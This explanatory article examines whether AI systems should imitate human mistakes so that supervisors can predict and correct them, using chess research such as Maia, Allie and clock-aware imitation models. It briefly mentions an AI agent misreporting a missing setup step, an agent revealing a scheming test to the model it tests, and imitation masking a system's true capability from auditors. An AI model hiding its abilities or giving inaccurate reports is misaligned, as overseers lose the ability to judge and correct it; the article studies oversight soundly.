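# Should AI systems imitate human mistakes so that their supervisors can predict them?

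## What is the proposal, and what would it help supervisors do?

Some researchers have suggested that AI systems working under human supervision should make human-like errors, meaning the mistakes that people of a stated skill level make in the same situations, and about as often. They argue that people already know how to expect, notice and repair one another's mistakes. The supervisor is whoever is responsible for anticipating, checking and correcting what the system does. Most of the evidence on whether machines can learn to make such mistakes comes from chess, where programs trained on ordinary players' games reproduce those players' moves, including the bad ones.

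For example, in the common chess opening 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4 Nf6 4.Ng5 d5 5.exd5, a white pawn attacks one of Black's knights, and Black's other knight can take that pawn. Taking it (5...Nxd5) looks natural and is the most popular reply in club play, according to Chessiverse's online opening guide, *Italian Game*. But it lets White sacrifice a knight on f7 to draw the black king into the open, which is crushing against anyone who does not know the defence. An engine, a program built to find the strongest move, would normally choose 5...Na5. This moves the attacked knight to the edge of the board, where it attacks White's bishop, and gives Black active play in return for a pawn. A deliberately weakened engine has no consistent reply. Stockfish, generally considered the strongest engine, has a reduced-strength setting that uses a random number to pick among several candidate moves, so it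 might play 5...Na5 in one game and 5...b5 in the next, which attacks the bishop with a pawn but leaves the knight to be taken.

Suppose a club player has to supervise Black's moves. They would expect 5...Nxd5 and understand it at once. They might need 5...Na5 explained to them, and 5...b5 even more so. Opening theory warns against 5...Nxd5, but a supervisor who would have played it themselves has little reason to stop it.

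### Where the idea comes from

The most general statement of the proposal is *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), an essay in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* by a security technologist and a data scientist. It begins with the safeguards that societies have built against human error. Casinos rotate their dealers, hospital staff count surgical instruments, and publishers employ copyeditors. These safeguards work because human mistakes follow familiar patterns. People make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, make them in clusters (one calculus mistake usually has others near it), make more of them when tired, and will often admit to not knowing. Schneier and Sanders find none of these patterns in large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, whose errors seem to come at random, evenly across topics, and with full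 confidence.

They draw two possible lines of research from this. One is to engineer models that make more human-like mistakes, and the other is to build new safeguards against the strange ones. For example, a supervisor could ask a model the same question many times in different words and combine the answers, which a human employee would not tolerate. For the first line, they suggest adapting reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its responses, to penalise mistakes more heavily the less intelligible they are.

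The essay reports no experiment and does not choose between the two lines. It also draws the contrast between human and AI mistakes rather sharply, as Schneier and Sanders partly concede, since rewording a question can change people's survey answers as well as a language model's answers. The essay describes the models of early 2025, but the underlying worry remains. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect AI agents that do safety research to make "alien mistakes", which reviewers may struggle to spot even when they are easy to fix. From here on, an alien error means one that people of comparable overall skill would rarely make. Their example is a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. An agent writes a test for whether a model is secretly scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose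 to the model.

Bowkis and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the suggested training method. Raters can penalise only the mistakes they notice, so training on human approval tends to leave the errors they are least likely to catch, which may not be the errors people make.

The idea also appears in chess research. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, observed that algorithms approach problems so differently from people that they may be hard to learn from, or even dangerous to follow, in fields where regulation will keep a human in charge. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built a chess program called Allie that plays like people of a chosen strength, and they name the oversight of superhuman systems as a possible use. They did not test that use, since people played against Allie but nobody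 supervised it. One player praised Allie because it "makes human mistakes", whereas the lowest level of Stockfish makes "absurd mistakes".

### Three jobs of a supervisor

Today, AI oversight ultimately depends on human judgement. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes human supervisors as fast becoming the weak link, because AI systems produce increasingly long and complex work. Whether human-like mistakes by AI would make supervisors' work easier depends on which part of that work is considered.

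Anticipating means forecasting what the system will do next. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a case from outside chess, a recorded session of an AI agent working on a software project. The agent tried to read a script at the wrong location, although its own earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had inspected code that contained the step. After the first error, a supervisor could take over, check the agent's later claims more closely, or let it continue. The sensible choice depends on what the first error suggests about later ones. Most supervisors have a rough sense of this with a human colleague. Someone who misplaces a file is perhaps tired and will make more small mistakes. That sense would carry over to the agent if its errors followed the same patterns. Otherwise, the supervisor has to learn new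 patterns or do without a forecast.

Imitation may well harm auditing, which means finding out what a system can do and why it acted as it did. Watching a program play like a beginner doesn't reveal whether it can play better, and *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) warns that an overseer who relies on such behaviour may underestimate what the system could do under other conditions. The reasons for an action are also hard to recover. When a club player chooses 5...Nxd5, a good guess is that they overlooked the knight sacrifice. A model trained on club players' games chooses it because players of that strength usually play it, so the same guess about the model may be quite wrong.

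Correcting means noticing an error and repairing it before it does damage. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch AI agents' errors, because they occur at rates and in patterns that such review does not detect, while the agents' actions can be harmful or irreversible. Existing checks should work better on human-like errors, but a supervisor who shares the system's blind spots will tend to miss some of its mistakes. Many of the safeguards that Schneier and Sanders list work because they do not depend on the attention that lapsed. For example, counting the instruments reveals a missing clamp however tired the surgeon is. A club player checking a model of club players is a much less independent check.

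### Why chess, and how it measures a mistake

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg set three conditions for a test case. The machine must be better than people, so that its own limits don't prevent it from matching any human level. Researchers need a very large number of recorded human decisions, each with its exact context. Those decisions must come from people of widely different skill. Chess meets all three conditions. Programs have clearly outplayed the best humans since about 2005, people played more than a billion games online in 2019 alone, and the players range from beginners to the world champion. Very strong chess programs can also evaluate every move with little computation, an advantage that most supervised work lacks.

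A player's skill is measured by a rating, often called Elo after the inventor of the best-known system. It is computed from the player's results against other rated players, and it rises more after a win over a stronger opponent than after a win over a weaker one. Under the Elo formula, a player who leads by D points can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 0.76, in line with the win rate of roughly 75% that *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) gives. On Lichess, the free online platform whose games most of this research uses, the average rating in 2020 was 1525, and about one player in ten was rated above 2000. Ratings are meaningful only within a group whose members play one another. The developers of Stockfish consider it almost impossible to rate their engine on the human scale, because no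 person would draw or win enough games against it.

Chess engines get much of their strength from search, which means examining possible continuations before choosing a move. In its simplest form, the program tries each of its own moves and each reply, scores every resulting position, and picks the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's best reply. It then repeats the process one half-move deeper. The search depth is the number of half-moves it looks ahead. Stockfish reaches great depths by discarding more than nine-tenths of the possible moves along the way.

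The score is measured in centipawns, traditionally hundredths of the value of a pawn, and a move's centipawn loss is how much worse it is than the engine's best move. A pawn matters a great deal in a level game but hardly at all in one already won, so researchers convert scores into chances of winning. Jiao and colleagues use a formula from Lichess in which a score of c centipawns gives a winning chance of 1/(1 + e^(−0.00368c)). Losing 100 centipawns lowers a player's chance of winning from 50% to about 41% in a level position, but only from 95% to 93% when the player is 800 centipawns ahead. A blunder is a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least about 10 percentage points, which takes a loss of roughly 110 centipawns in a level position and far more in a winning one.

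### Three designs that are easy to confuse

The oldest way to give people a beatable chess opponent is to weaken a strong engine, usually by limiting its search depth. This does not produce human-like play. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested Stockfish at depths from 1 to 15 and measured its move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a program's most likely move is the one the human played. The versions they report matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and each matched players rated 1900 better than players rated 1100. If shallow search resembled weak human thinking, the shallow versions should have matched the weak players best. Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess*, a plain-language account by the same team, describes the weakened engine's play as ordinary Stockfish play "with a lot of noise mixed in".

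Adding randomness to an engine's choice of move can also produce odd mistakes. In *How does stockfish level 2 work in lichess?*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, a user posted a game in which the weakened engine moved a rook to h3 when moving a rook to h8 would have been checkmate. As the user pointed out, limited search cannot explain this, because even the shallowest search covers a mate in one. Beginners miss such mates because they don't see them, whereas the program had very probably found the mate before the random draw selected another move. A contributor to another thread, *Blunder option*, complained of the opposite fault, "blunders" that only count as blunders because of some far-fetched tactic. These are anecdotes, but they fit the measurements. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817* (2026) also records a fix to Stockfish's reduced-strength setting, which could crash the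 program or return an illegal move in certain endgames.

A weakened engine can still match people's results. Zhang and colleagues measure this with the skill calibration error, the gap between a system's measured rating against a group of players and that group's average rating. A program that performs like a 1600 player against opponents who average 1500 has an error of 100. An engine could have an error of zero, winning exactly half its games, and still choose moves that hardly anyone at that level would play.

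Another design leaves the strong system at full strength and pairs it with a model of human behaviour. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether a person is about to blunder in a position, and suggested that it would be a valuable guide for human partners. In the opening position above, the engine would play 5...Na5, while the human model would predict that a club player probably expects the capture. This design is a rival to the proposal because the acting system makes no human-like errors.

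The proposal is to train AI systems on human behaviour, including the errors. A chess program trained for results, such as the engine Leela, plays against itself and shifts towards moves that lead to wins. A program trained by imitation is given positions from human games and shifts towards whatever move the human played next, good or bad. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg describe this as changing the question from "What move should be played?" to "What move will a human play?". Their program Maia learned this way, as did Allie. Later versions of Maia are rating-conditioned models, which take a rating as input and predict what a player of that rating would do. The project's website, Maia Chess, gives the range as 600 to 2600. The newest design in the line, *Chessformer* (2026), is part of the same effort to make chess systems "human-compatible" as well as strong.

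Move-matching accuracy is the standard test of such models. It cannot reach 100% because, as Tang and colleagues note, even the same player will not always make the same choice in the same position. It also counts every position equally, so a model can get much of its score from predicting sensible moves and still be poor at predicting mistakes.

How often an imitator errs also depends on the sampling temperature, which determines how the program draws a move from the model's list of probabilities. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the model gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At temperature 1 the program plays them in those proportions. At 0.5 the probability of the most likely move rises to about 66%, and at 0.1 to more than 99%. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed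 that at low temperatures a model trained only on human games can sometimes outplay everyone whose games it learned from. Similarly, *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* (Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues) compares playing the version trained on 1100-rated players to playing a committee of them, whose individual lapses average out. At low temperatures, the program will make a mistake nearly every time if most players make it. It will almost never make a mistake that one player in five makes, although a supervisor of real players at that level would have to watch for it.

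## How does a model learn the mistakes of players at a given rating, and how closely does it reproduce them?

Weakened chess engines would be the easiest source of human-like errors, since they already exist at every strength. To test whether they play like people, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built nine test sets from Lichess games, one for each 100-point band of ratings from 1100 to 1900. Each set held 10,000 games, or about 500,000 positions. They excluded the first ten half-moves of every game, which many players have memorized, and any move made with less than 30 seconds left, when people sometimes move at random. A program that plays like people rated 1300 should match more moves in the 1300 set than in any other.

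Stockfish showed no such peak, since its accuracy rose with the players' rating at every search depth. The depth mattered little. Among players rated 1900, Stockfish matched 39% of moves at a depth of one half-move, 35% at five and 41% at fifteen. The versions limited to depths of 11, 13 and 15 did almost equally well, although they differ considerably in strength. The strongest version of Stockfish was the best at predicting 1100-rated players, although it plays far better than any of them.

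Leela's self-play starts from random moves, so another way to get a weak player is to use a copy saved early in training. Of the eight copies in the study, the strongest matched up to 46% of human moves and the weakest no more than 26%, but each copy's accuracy hardly changed with the players' rating. One copy matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. An early copy of Leela loses games as a beginner does, but its mistakes come from incomplete training and don't match those of any particular group of players.

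### Learning from the moves people chose

Maia uses a small network of the same kind as Leela's, but trains it on human games. For each position, the network gives every legal move a probability. Training adjusts the network to reduce the penalty −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the move the human played. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 3.0 if it was 5%, whether the move was good or bad.

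This is enough to teach the network to make mistakes at the right frequency. Suppose that in some position 60% of players castle, 30% take a pawn and lose a knight for it, and 10% play a third move. If the network gives these moves probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, its average penalty is −(0.6 log p₁ + 0.3 log p₂ + 0.1 log p₃), which is smallest when the probabilities equal the players' shares. A network that gave the losing capture only 10% because it is a bad move would have a higher average penalty. But hardly any position recurs outside the opening and the late endgame, so there are rarely enough examples of the same position to count the players' choices. The network has to estimate the shares from similar-looking positions, and the estimates can be wrong.

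McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine networks, one per rating band, on 12 million games each. The networks do not search ahead. Each predicted the moves of players near its own band best, which no engine had done. The network for 1100-rated players reached 50.8% accuracy, and the one for 1900-rated players reached 52.9%. The worst pairing, the 1900 network predicting 1100-rated players, still matched 46% of moves, as many as the best engine matched for players at any rating.

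Most of the networks were best at predicting players one rating band above those they had learned from. The committee effect described earlier may be part of the reason, because a network's most likely move leaves out individual lapses, so it resembles a slightly better player's. Stronger players are also somewhat easier to predict.

Giving the network the previous six moves by each player raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Adding even ten steps of search lowered it by 5 to 10 points, presumably because search finds the replies that the human missed.

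The networks for the 1100 and 1900 rating bands chose the same move in 65% of positions, even though the Elo formula predicts that a player rated 1900 would score about 99% against one rated 1100. Most moves in a game are ones that nearly everybody would play. Weak and strong players differ in the remaining third or so, and only some of those moves are serious mistakes.

A player's skill is hard to infer from a few moves. Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, built simple statistical models of move sequences for seven skill groups and used them to guess which group a game came from, based on its first 16 half-moves. They were right 31.7% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Their models use only the last four half-moves and don't represent the board, so better methods could probably guess more accurately.

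### One network for every rating

Networks trained separately for each rating can make inconsistent predictions. In the same position, the 1300 network may predict the right move, the 1400 network a terrible one and the 1500 network the right one again. Real players seldom improve like that. Tang and colleagues found that, for the original Maia networks, the probability of the correct move rose at every step up in rating in only about 1% of positions. This matters because a supervisor who knows what 1400-rated play looks like will expect a system set to 1500 to make mostly the same mistakes, a little less often.

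Maia-2 is a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. Jiao and colleagues describe it as sorting ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Each category has its own vector, a list of numbers that the network learns in training. Changing a player's rating category changes the vector, while the position and the network's weights stay the same.

The first stage of the network turns the board into a set of feature maps, 8-by-8 grids that each record where some learned pattern occurs. An attention stage then combines the maps. Every map produces a query and a key, which are also vectors, and the better one map's query fits another map's key, the more of the other map's content it takes in. Maia-2 adds the ratings to the queries:

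Q* = Q + [e_a, e_o]W

Here Q is the query computed from the board, e_a and e_o are the vectors for the player to move and the opponent, and W is a matrix the network learns. Tang and colleagues call this skill-aware attention. The feature maps are identical for a beginner and a master, but the ratings change how much each map affects the choice of move. In the opening from the previous section, for example, a map that marks the weak square f7 could have much more influence at a rating of 2000 than at 1100.

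Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 on 169 million games, including extra games between players of very different strength. The probability the model assigned to the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions. Changing the rating of the player to move altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating altered it in up to 6%.

Categories are still coarse. Maia-2 treats a player rated 2050 and one rated 2600 alike. At the other extreme, a separate vector for every possible rating would leave too few games to learn each one from, and it would hide the fact that players rated 1500 and 1505 are practically the same. Zhang and colleagues avoided both problems in Allie by learning just two vectors, one for weak play and one for strong play, and mixing them. For a player rated k,

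e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong

Allie represents a player rated k by mixing a weak vector, which stands for a rating of 500, with a strong one, which stands for 3000. The weak vector's weight is γ = (3000 − k)/2500, so a 1500-rated player gets 0.6 of the weak vector and 0.4 of the strong one. Maia-3, the human-prediction model in *Chessformer*, places its endpoints at 0 and 5000, so γ = (5000 − k)/5000, and the same player gets 0.7 and 0.3. Raising the rating by 100 points shifts 0.04 of the weight to the strong vector in Allie, and 0.02 in Maia-3.

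The weights only mark a point on the line between the two vectors, and the rest of the network learns from the games what people at that point tend to play. They do not mean that a 1500-rated player is two-fifths grandmaster. Tang and colleagues had chosen categories because play does not change in proportion to rating. A mixture of two vectors also allows for this, because the later layers don't have to respond in proportion to the position on the line.

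Otherwise the two models are built differently. Allie processes a game as a language model processes a sentence, with each move as a word and the two rating vectors placed before the first move. It was trained on 91 million blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes. Besides moves, it predicts how long a person would think and when they would resign. Maia-3 represents the board as 64 squares and attaches the rating vectors to each square. Both models' developers balanced the training games across ratings, because some levels of play are far more common on Lichess than others.

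### How many moves the models match

*Chessformer* compares the models on the same 884,049 positions, which Zhang and colleagues had drawn from blitz games played in 2022.

| Model | Human moves matched | Parameters | Receives earlier moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million | yes |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% | 355 million | yes |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% | 355 million | yes |
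| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion | yes |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million | no |
| Maia, network nearest in rating | 51.6% | 92 million | no |

Maia-2 scored 53.25% on its own developers' test, but that figure isn't comparable with these because the test used slower games and averaged over three skill groups. Maia-2 trails the top model partly because it doesn't see earlier positions in the game. In a small version of Maia-3, adding the seven previous positions raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, and adding more than seven gave no further improvement. GPT-3.5, an old general-purpose language model from OpenAI, also matched more moves than Maia-2.

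The gains at the top of the table are modest and come mainly from strong players. For weaker players, accuracy levels off at around 50%, which *Chessformer* attributes to the randomness of their play. In the example with the losing capture, a perfect model would predict castling and be right 60% of the time, the best possible result for a model that names a single move. The maximum accuracy for a group of players is therefore the average share of the most popular move. Weaker players' choices vary more, so their maximum is lower, and even small models come close to it. Strong players choose the same move more often, but predicting that move takes more chess skill.

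Two results fit this explanation. Making the network larger helped several times as much with strong players as with weak ones, and Maia-3's lead over earlier models without search grew to as much as 5 percentage points among the strongest. But including the earlier moves in the game helped most with weak players, perhaps because they contain clues about the individual player.

If so, the ceiling depends partly on what information the model receives. A choice can look random given the board and a rating, yet be predictable from the player's habits. Predicting individuals used to require about 5,000 of a player's games, and *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, 2026) reduced that to 20. Two players rated 1500 may have different weaknesses, one in endgames and the other in defending against attacks on the king. A rating-conditioned model pools their moves, so it may make the first player's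 typical mistake on one move and the second player's on the next. Supervisors learn a colleague's weaknesses over time, but with such a model they could learn only the weaknesses that players of that rating share, plus any individual tendencies the model carries over from earlier moves in the game.

### Do the mistakes match too?

Sensible moves make up most of the accuracy score, so McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also sorted positions by how much the human's move had lowered the chance of winning. All the models matched the human's move less often as those moves got worse, but Maia still matched more of them than Leela did across almost the whole range, including blunders. Tang and colleagues found the same decline with Maia-2, though it was more accurate than the original Maia at most levels of move quality.

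Some of the decline is inevitable because a blunder is seldom the most popular move in a position. A model that predicts only one move will usually miss it, even if all its probabilities are correct. In the example, 30% of players lose the knight, and a model that gave that move a probability of exactly 30% would still be marked wrong for all of them. Scoring the probabilities themselves is a fairer test. The geometric mean of the probabilities Maia-2 gave to the moves people actually played was about 25%, against 21% for the best of the original Maia networks. Maia-2's advantage over Maia's 1900 network was clearer for blunders and smaller errors than for the best moves.

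A related measure, expected accuracy, is the average probability that a model gives to the human's move. It equals the share of moves the model would match, on average, if it sampled its moves at a temperature of 1. In the example, a perfect model would have an expected accuracy of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%, and an ordinary accuracy of 60%.

Ordinary accuracy and expected accuracy can move in opposite directions. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) steer an engine's network with written instructions, which can include the rating to imitate. They then trained a second version further on information about time and on extra tasks, such as predicting how the game would end. On Allie's blitz positions, the extra training lowered ordinary accuracy from 55.5% to 54.7% but raised expected accuracy from 42.2% to 43.8%. The second version was slightly worse at picking the most popular move, but its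 probabilities better matched how people's choices were spread across moves. Despite its lower ordinary accuracy, it is arguably the better imitator for a system that actually plays and is supposed to make the less common mistakes about as often as people do.

Expected accuracy pools good and bad moves. A more direct test is whether a model can predict when a person is about to blunder. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's blunder-predicting network was trained on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. They tested it on equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right half the time. Given only the board, the network was right 67.7% of the time. When it was also given the players' ratings, the remaining time and an engine's score of the position, this rose to 71.7%. The specialised network did far better than the Maia networks, which they also tried on this task.

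That comparison is a reason to doubt the proposal, because Maia was the best predictor of human moves at the time but was poor at predicting when a human would go wrong. It doesn't prove that imitation has to fail here, since the two networks learned from different mixes of positions and the specialised one had more information. Newer models may also do better.

Blunders were easier to predict for groups of players than for individuals. For positions that had occurred many times, a larger network correctly predicted 76.9% of the time whether more than a tenth of the players had blundered. Averaging over many people removes some of the noise in a single decision. Group predictions also suit a supervisor who has to plan for a kind of error but needn't foresee every instance of it.

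### What makes people blunder

A model has to reproduce whatever makes human errors more or less likely. The obvious candidates are the player's skill, the time available and the difficulty of the position. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, compared the three in endgames with at most six pieces on the board, counting kings and pawns. Computers have solved all such positions, so researchers can identify mistakes without an engine's estimate. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss. This is a stricter standard than the 10-point drop in winning chances used elsewhere in this section. Their data contained 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an online server and 880,000 by elite tournament players.

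They measured difficulty in a very simple way, as the share of legal moves that are blunders. Call it β. The error rates that they observed roughly follow a formula in which a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder:

chance of a blunder = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the elite players. If 10 of 20 legal moves are blunders, the formula gives amateurs a 6% chance of choosing one and elite players a 1% chance. If 18 of the 20 are blunders, the chances rise to 38% and 8%.

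Difficulty mattered far more than rating or remaining time. Raising β by 0.2 increased the amateurs' error rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did. Elite players rated 2700 blundered more often at β = 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at β = 0.3. Anderson and colleagues also trained a program to predict blunders, again with equal numbers of blunders and other moves. It was right 75% of the time using features of the position, 55% using only the players' ratings, and 53% using only the remaining time. Adding ratings and time to the features of the position made no difference to its accuracy.

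Skill and time do affect blunders when the position is held fixed. In 25 positions that had each produced more than 500 blunders, predictions of whether a player would blunder were right 62% of the time using only the player's rating, 54% using only the clocks, and 63% using both. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. A model in which the correct move always became likelier with rating would be wrong about those positions, so Maia-2's 27% is not necessarily too low.

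Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even in the same position with the same time left. Thinking for longer usually meant that the player did not know what to do. A supervisor who sees a colleague hesitate can take the hesitation as a sign to check the work, but a system that imitates only the moves would not give that sign.

Anderson and colleagues also tested how well people recognise positions in which others go wrong. They showed visitors from two chess forums pairs of endgames, with the players' ratings and remaining time, and asked in which of the two White had blundered. Over about 6,000 answers from 720 people, the visitors were right 69% of the time, and the program 79%. This bears on the claim that people already know how to expect one another's errors, since they did better than chance but worse than a program that mostly counts bad moves. The program had an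 unfair advantage, though, because its count came from the complete solution of the endgame.

A model could predict most moves well while making little use of the players' rating or the clock. High average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model makes mistakes more often in the situations where people do.

### What happens when the clock runs down

The clock is a good test of this because the best-known models do not take the time remaining as input. Maia-3's developers removed every position after a player first had less than 30 seconds left. Zhang and colleagues kept those positions when they trained Allie, but gave the network only the time control, the rules that set how much time players get for the whole game. Without the time remaining, a network trained on those positions can at best learn an average of hurried and unhurried play.

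Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, built two nearly identical networks based on the design of Maia-3, each with about 23 million parameters. One receives four extra inputs, which describe the time allowed for the game, each player's remaining time and the pace of the last eight half-moves. The other receives constants in their place. Both learned from the same 1.8 billion Lichess positions, which included very fast games and moves made with only seconds left on the clock. The test used about 1.5 million positions from games played in May 2026, after the training data ended.

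Across all positions, the model with clock information matched 56.2% of moves, and the model without it matched 55.5%. The gap grew to 2.4 points (59.0% against 56.6%) under severe time pressure, when less than 5% of the starting time remained (nine seconds in a three-minute game). Only about 3% of the test positions were of this kind, so they had little effect on the average.

The two models differed more in the quality of their moves. Dziwniel and Lu sampled moves from both at a temperature of 1 and scored them with Stockfish. People's average centipawn loss was 60 when they had more than half their time left and 136 in severe time pressure. The clock-aware model stayed within a few centipawns of the human figure throughout. The clock-blind model played too weakly when players had plenty of time and too strongly when they had little, with a gap of 15 centipawns in severe time pressure.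 Over a whole game these errors partly cancel, so its overall level could look about right.

They then counted blunders in positions where the human player really had been in severe time pressure.

| Who chose the move | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| Human players | 11.6% |
| Clock-aware model, real clock | 11.4% |
| Clock-blind model | 9.5% |
| Clock-aware model, clock input set to a comfortable value | 9.0% |

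In the last row, the network and the boards stayed the same and only the inputs for the clock and recent pace changed, which cut the blunder rate from 11.4% to 9.0%. Keeping the boards the same helps to isolate the cause, because time pressure tends to come with certain kinds of position, such as endgames, and these could have contributed to a difference between the two models. Most of the blunders remained, as the findings of Anderson and colleagues would suggest, since the positions tested here are hard even for someone with time to think.

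Under severe time pressure, when people blunder most, the clock-blind model made nearly a fifth fewer blunders than people did. The shortfall did not show up in its accuracy, which was higher under severe time pressure (56.6% of moves matched) than when players had plenty of time (54.2%). Hurried moves are apparently both worse and easier to predict. A supervisor who relied on this model's accuracy, or on its average playing level, would expect too few errors during a time scramble and plan too few checks.

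Time pressure may also help explain why people who played Allie complained that it blundered too often late in the game, even though it predicted human moves most accurately there. People often reach late positions with little time left. A network trained on those positions without the remaining time as an input could well play as if it were short of time even when it isn't. Nobody has tested this explanation, and knowing that their opponent was a program may have affected the players' judgement.

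The clock-aware model also matched human move times more closely. Under severe time pressure, people took 1.2 seconds per move on average. The clock-aware model predicted 1.3 seconds, and the clock-blind model predicted 3.1.

Dziwniel and Lu also trained a larger clock-aware model, with 79 million parameters, and compared it with the published Maia-3. Under Maia-3's own test conditions, which leave out time trouble, the new model led by only 0.4 points (57.9% against 57.5%). It led by 1.3 points on the full set and by 4.9 in severe time pressure. The two models also differ in their training data, but shuffling the clock inputs between positions removed 4.3 of the 4.9 points. Maia-3's 57.1% in the table above therefore applies only to play outside time trouble.

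The blunder rates are less certain than the differences in accuracy, because they come from a single training run of each model, whereas the differences in accuracy held up in three pairs of shorter runs. Another reason for caution is that all the games are from Lichess. Similar blunder rates, 11.4% against 11.6%, also don't show that the model and the people blundered in the same positions or in the same way, and the definition of a human-like error requires both. The model could have come close to the human rate while making many errors that people wouldn't make. The clock-aware model's higher accuracy in those positions makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

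*ChessMimic* (Johnson, 2026) also takes the clock as an input. It returns to a separate network for each 100-point rating band and gives each one the remaining time and the recent moves. These networks predicted human moves better than Maia-2 in every band, and a version with 9 million parameters fell between the 5-million and 23-million versions of Maia-3 in accuracy. Accurate prediction evidently doesn't require a single network for all ratings. Johnson accepted the less efficient design to calibrate each level more sharply, but separate training made the original Maia networks contradict one another.

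Whatever the model's design, the quality of its imitation depends on the games it was trained on. When Siu and Istead set UniMaia to ratings far below those in its training data, its play drifted back towards stronger moves. Lichess had not assigned ratings below 600 in the years they used, so the network had no examples of such players, and they suspect that the underlying engine took over. A supervisor who set the model to 400 would see fewer of the mistakes that a 400-rated player makes.

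## How much playing strength does fidelity to human play cost?

A model that chose its moves exactly as players rated 1500 do would win about as often as they do. If the same system could otherwise play at 3000, its supervisor would be giving up 1,500 rating points to get familiar mistakes. No training method could avoid that loss, because the results follow from the moves. In practice, no model copies people exactly. Some imitators play better than the people they learned from and others play much worse, so making a model more faithful can lower its strength or raise it.

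### Mistakes that cancel out

The sampling temperature is the easiest thing to change, since it needs no retraining. *Transcendence* explains why a low temperature can make a model better than every player whose games it learned from. A model trained on many people's games learns how often they choose each move on average. At a temperature of 1, it plays moves with those frequencies, and the paper proves that it then cannot do better than the best of the players, assuming that they all count equally in every position. At a temperature near 0, it plays the most common choice, as if the players had voted. This can produce better play than any one of them if they make different mistakes.

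Suppose three equally large groups of players face the same position. In each group, 40% find the good move and 60% play a blunder that no other group plays. A model trained on all of them gives the good move a probability of 40% and each of the three blunders 20%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them, so the good move's probability rises to 0.16/(0.16 + 3 × 0.04), or 57%. As the temperature approaches 0, that probability approaches 100%. But if all three groups play the same blunder, the blunder starts at 60%, and lowering the temperature raises its probability towards 100% instead.

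| Temperature | Good move played, if each group has its own blunder | Good move played, if all groups share one blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

A supervisor who knew these players well would expect a blunder six times out of ten in either case. People do make the shared blunder, but at a low temperature the model makes it far more often than they do, so the error is no longer fully human-like.

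Lowering the temperature doesn't change move-matching accuracy, because the most likely move is the same at every temperature. A developer could gain strength this way and report the same accuracy, even though the model no longer made the less common mistakes.

*Transcendence* tests the argument with three networks of 50 million parameters each, trained on Lichess games from 2023. The networks learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. They received neither ratings nor a picture of the board, and played by continuing the written record of a game, as a language model continues a text. Each played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1500 has an expected score of about 95% against one rated 1000, so the first network had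 become far stronger than the players it learned from. At a temperature of 1, neither of these two networks surpassed the players it had learned from.

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 gained no such advantage at any temperature. *Transcendence* suggests that its training games were not varied enough. In positions common enough to compare, choices varied most in the games of players rated up to 1000 and least in those of players rated up to 1500. Perhaps a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500-rated player who often slips, but a player rated 1500 lacks some of what a 2000-rated player understands, which a vote among 1500-rated players could not supply.

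This explanation is plausible but not established. Most middlegame positions occur only once, so the comparison mainly covers openings and endgames. A network that must infer the position from a list of moves may also be limited to a rating near 1500, whatever games it is trained on. And the ratings come from games against weakened engines, not people.

The gain in strength came largely from a small number of positions. In 100 games played by the network limited to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its chance of winning by an average of 2.2 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. A supervisor who knew how 1000-rated players make mistakes would probably have been watching for them in those positions.

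### Strong players are hard to imitate without search

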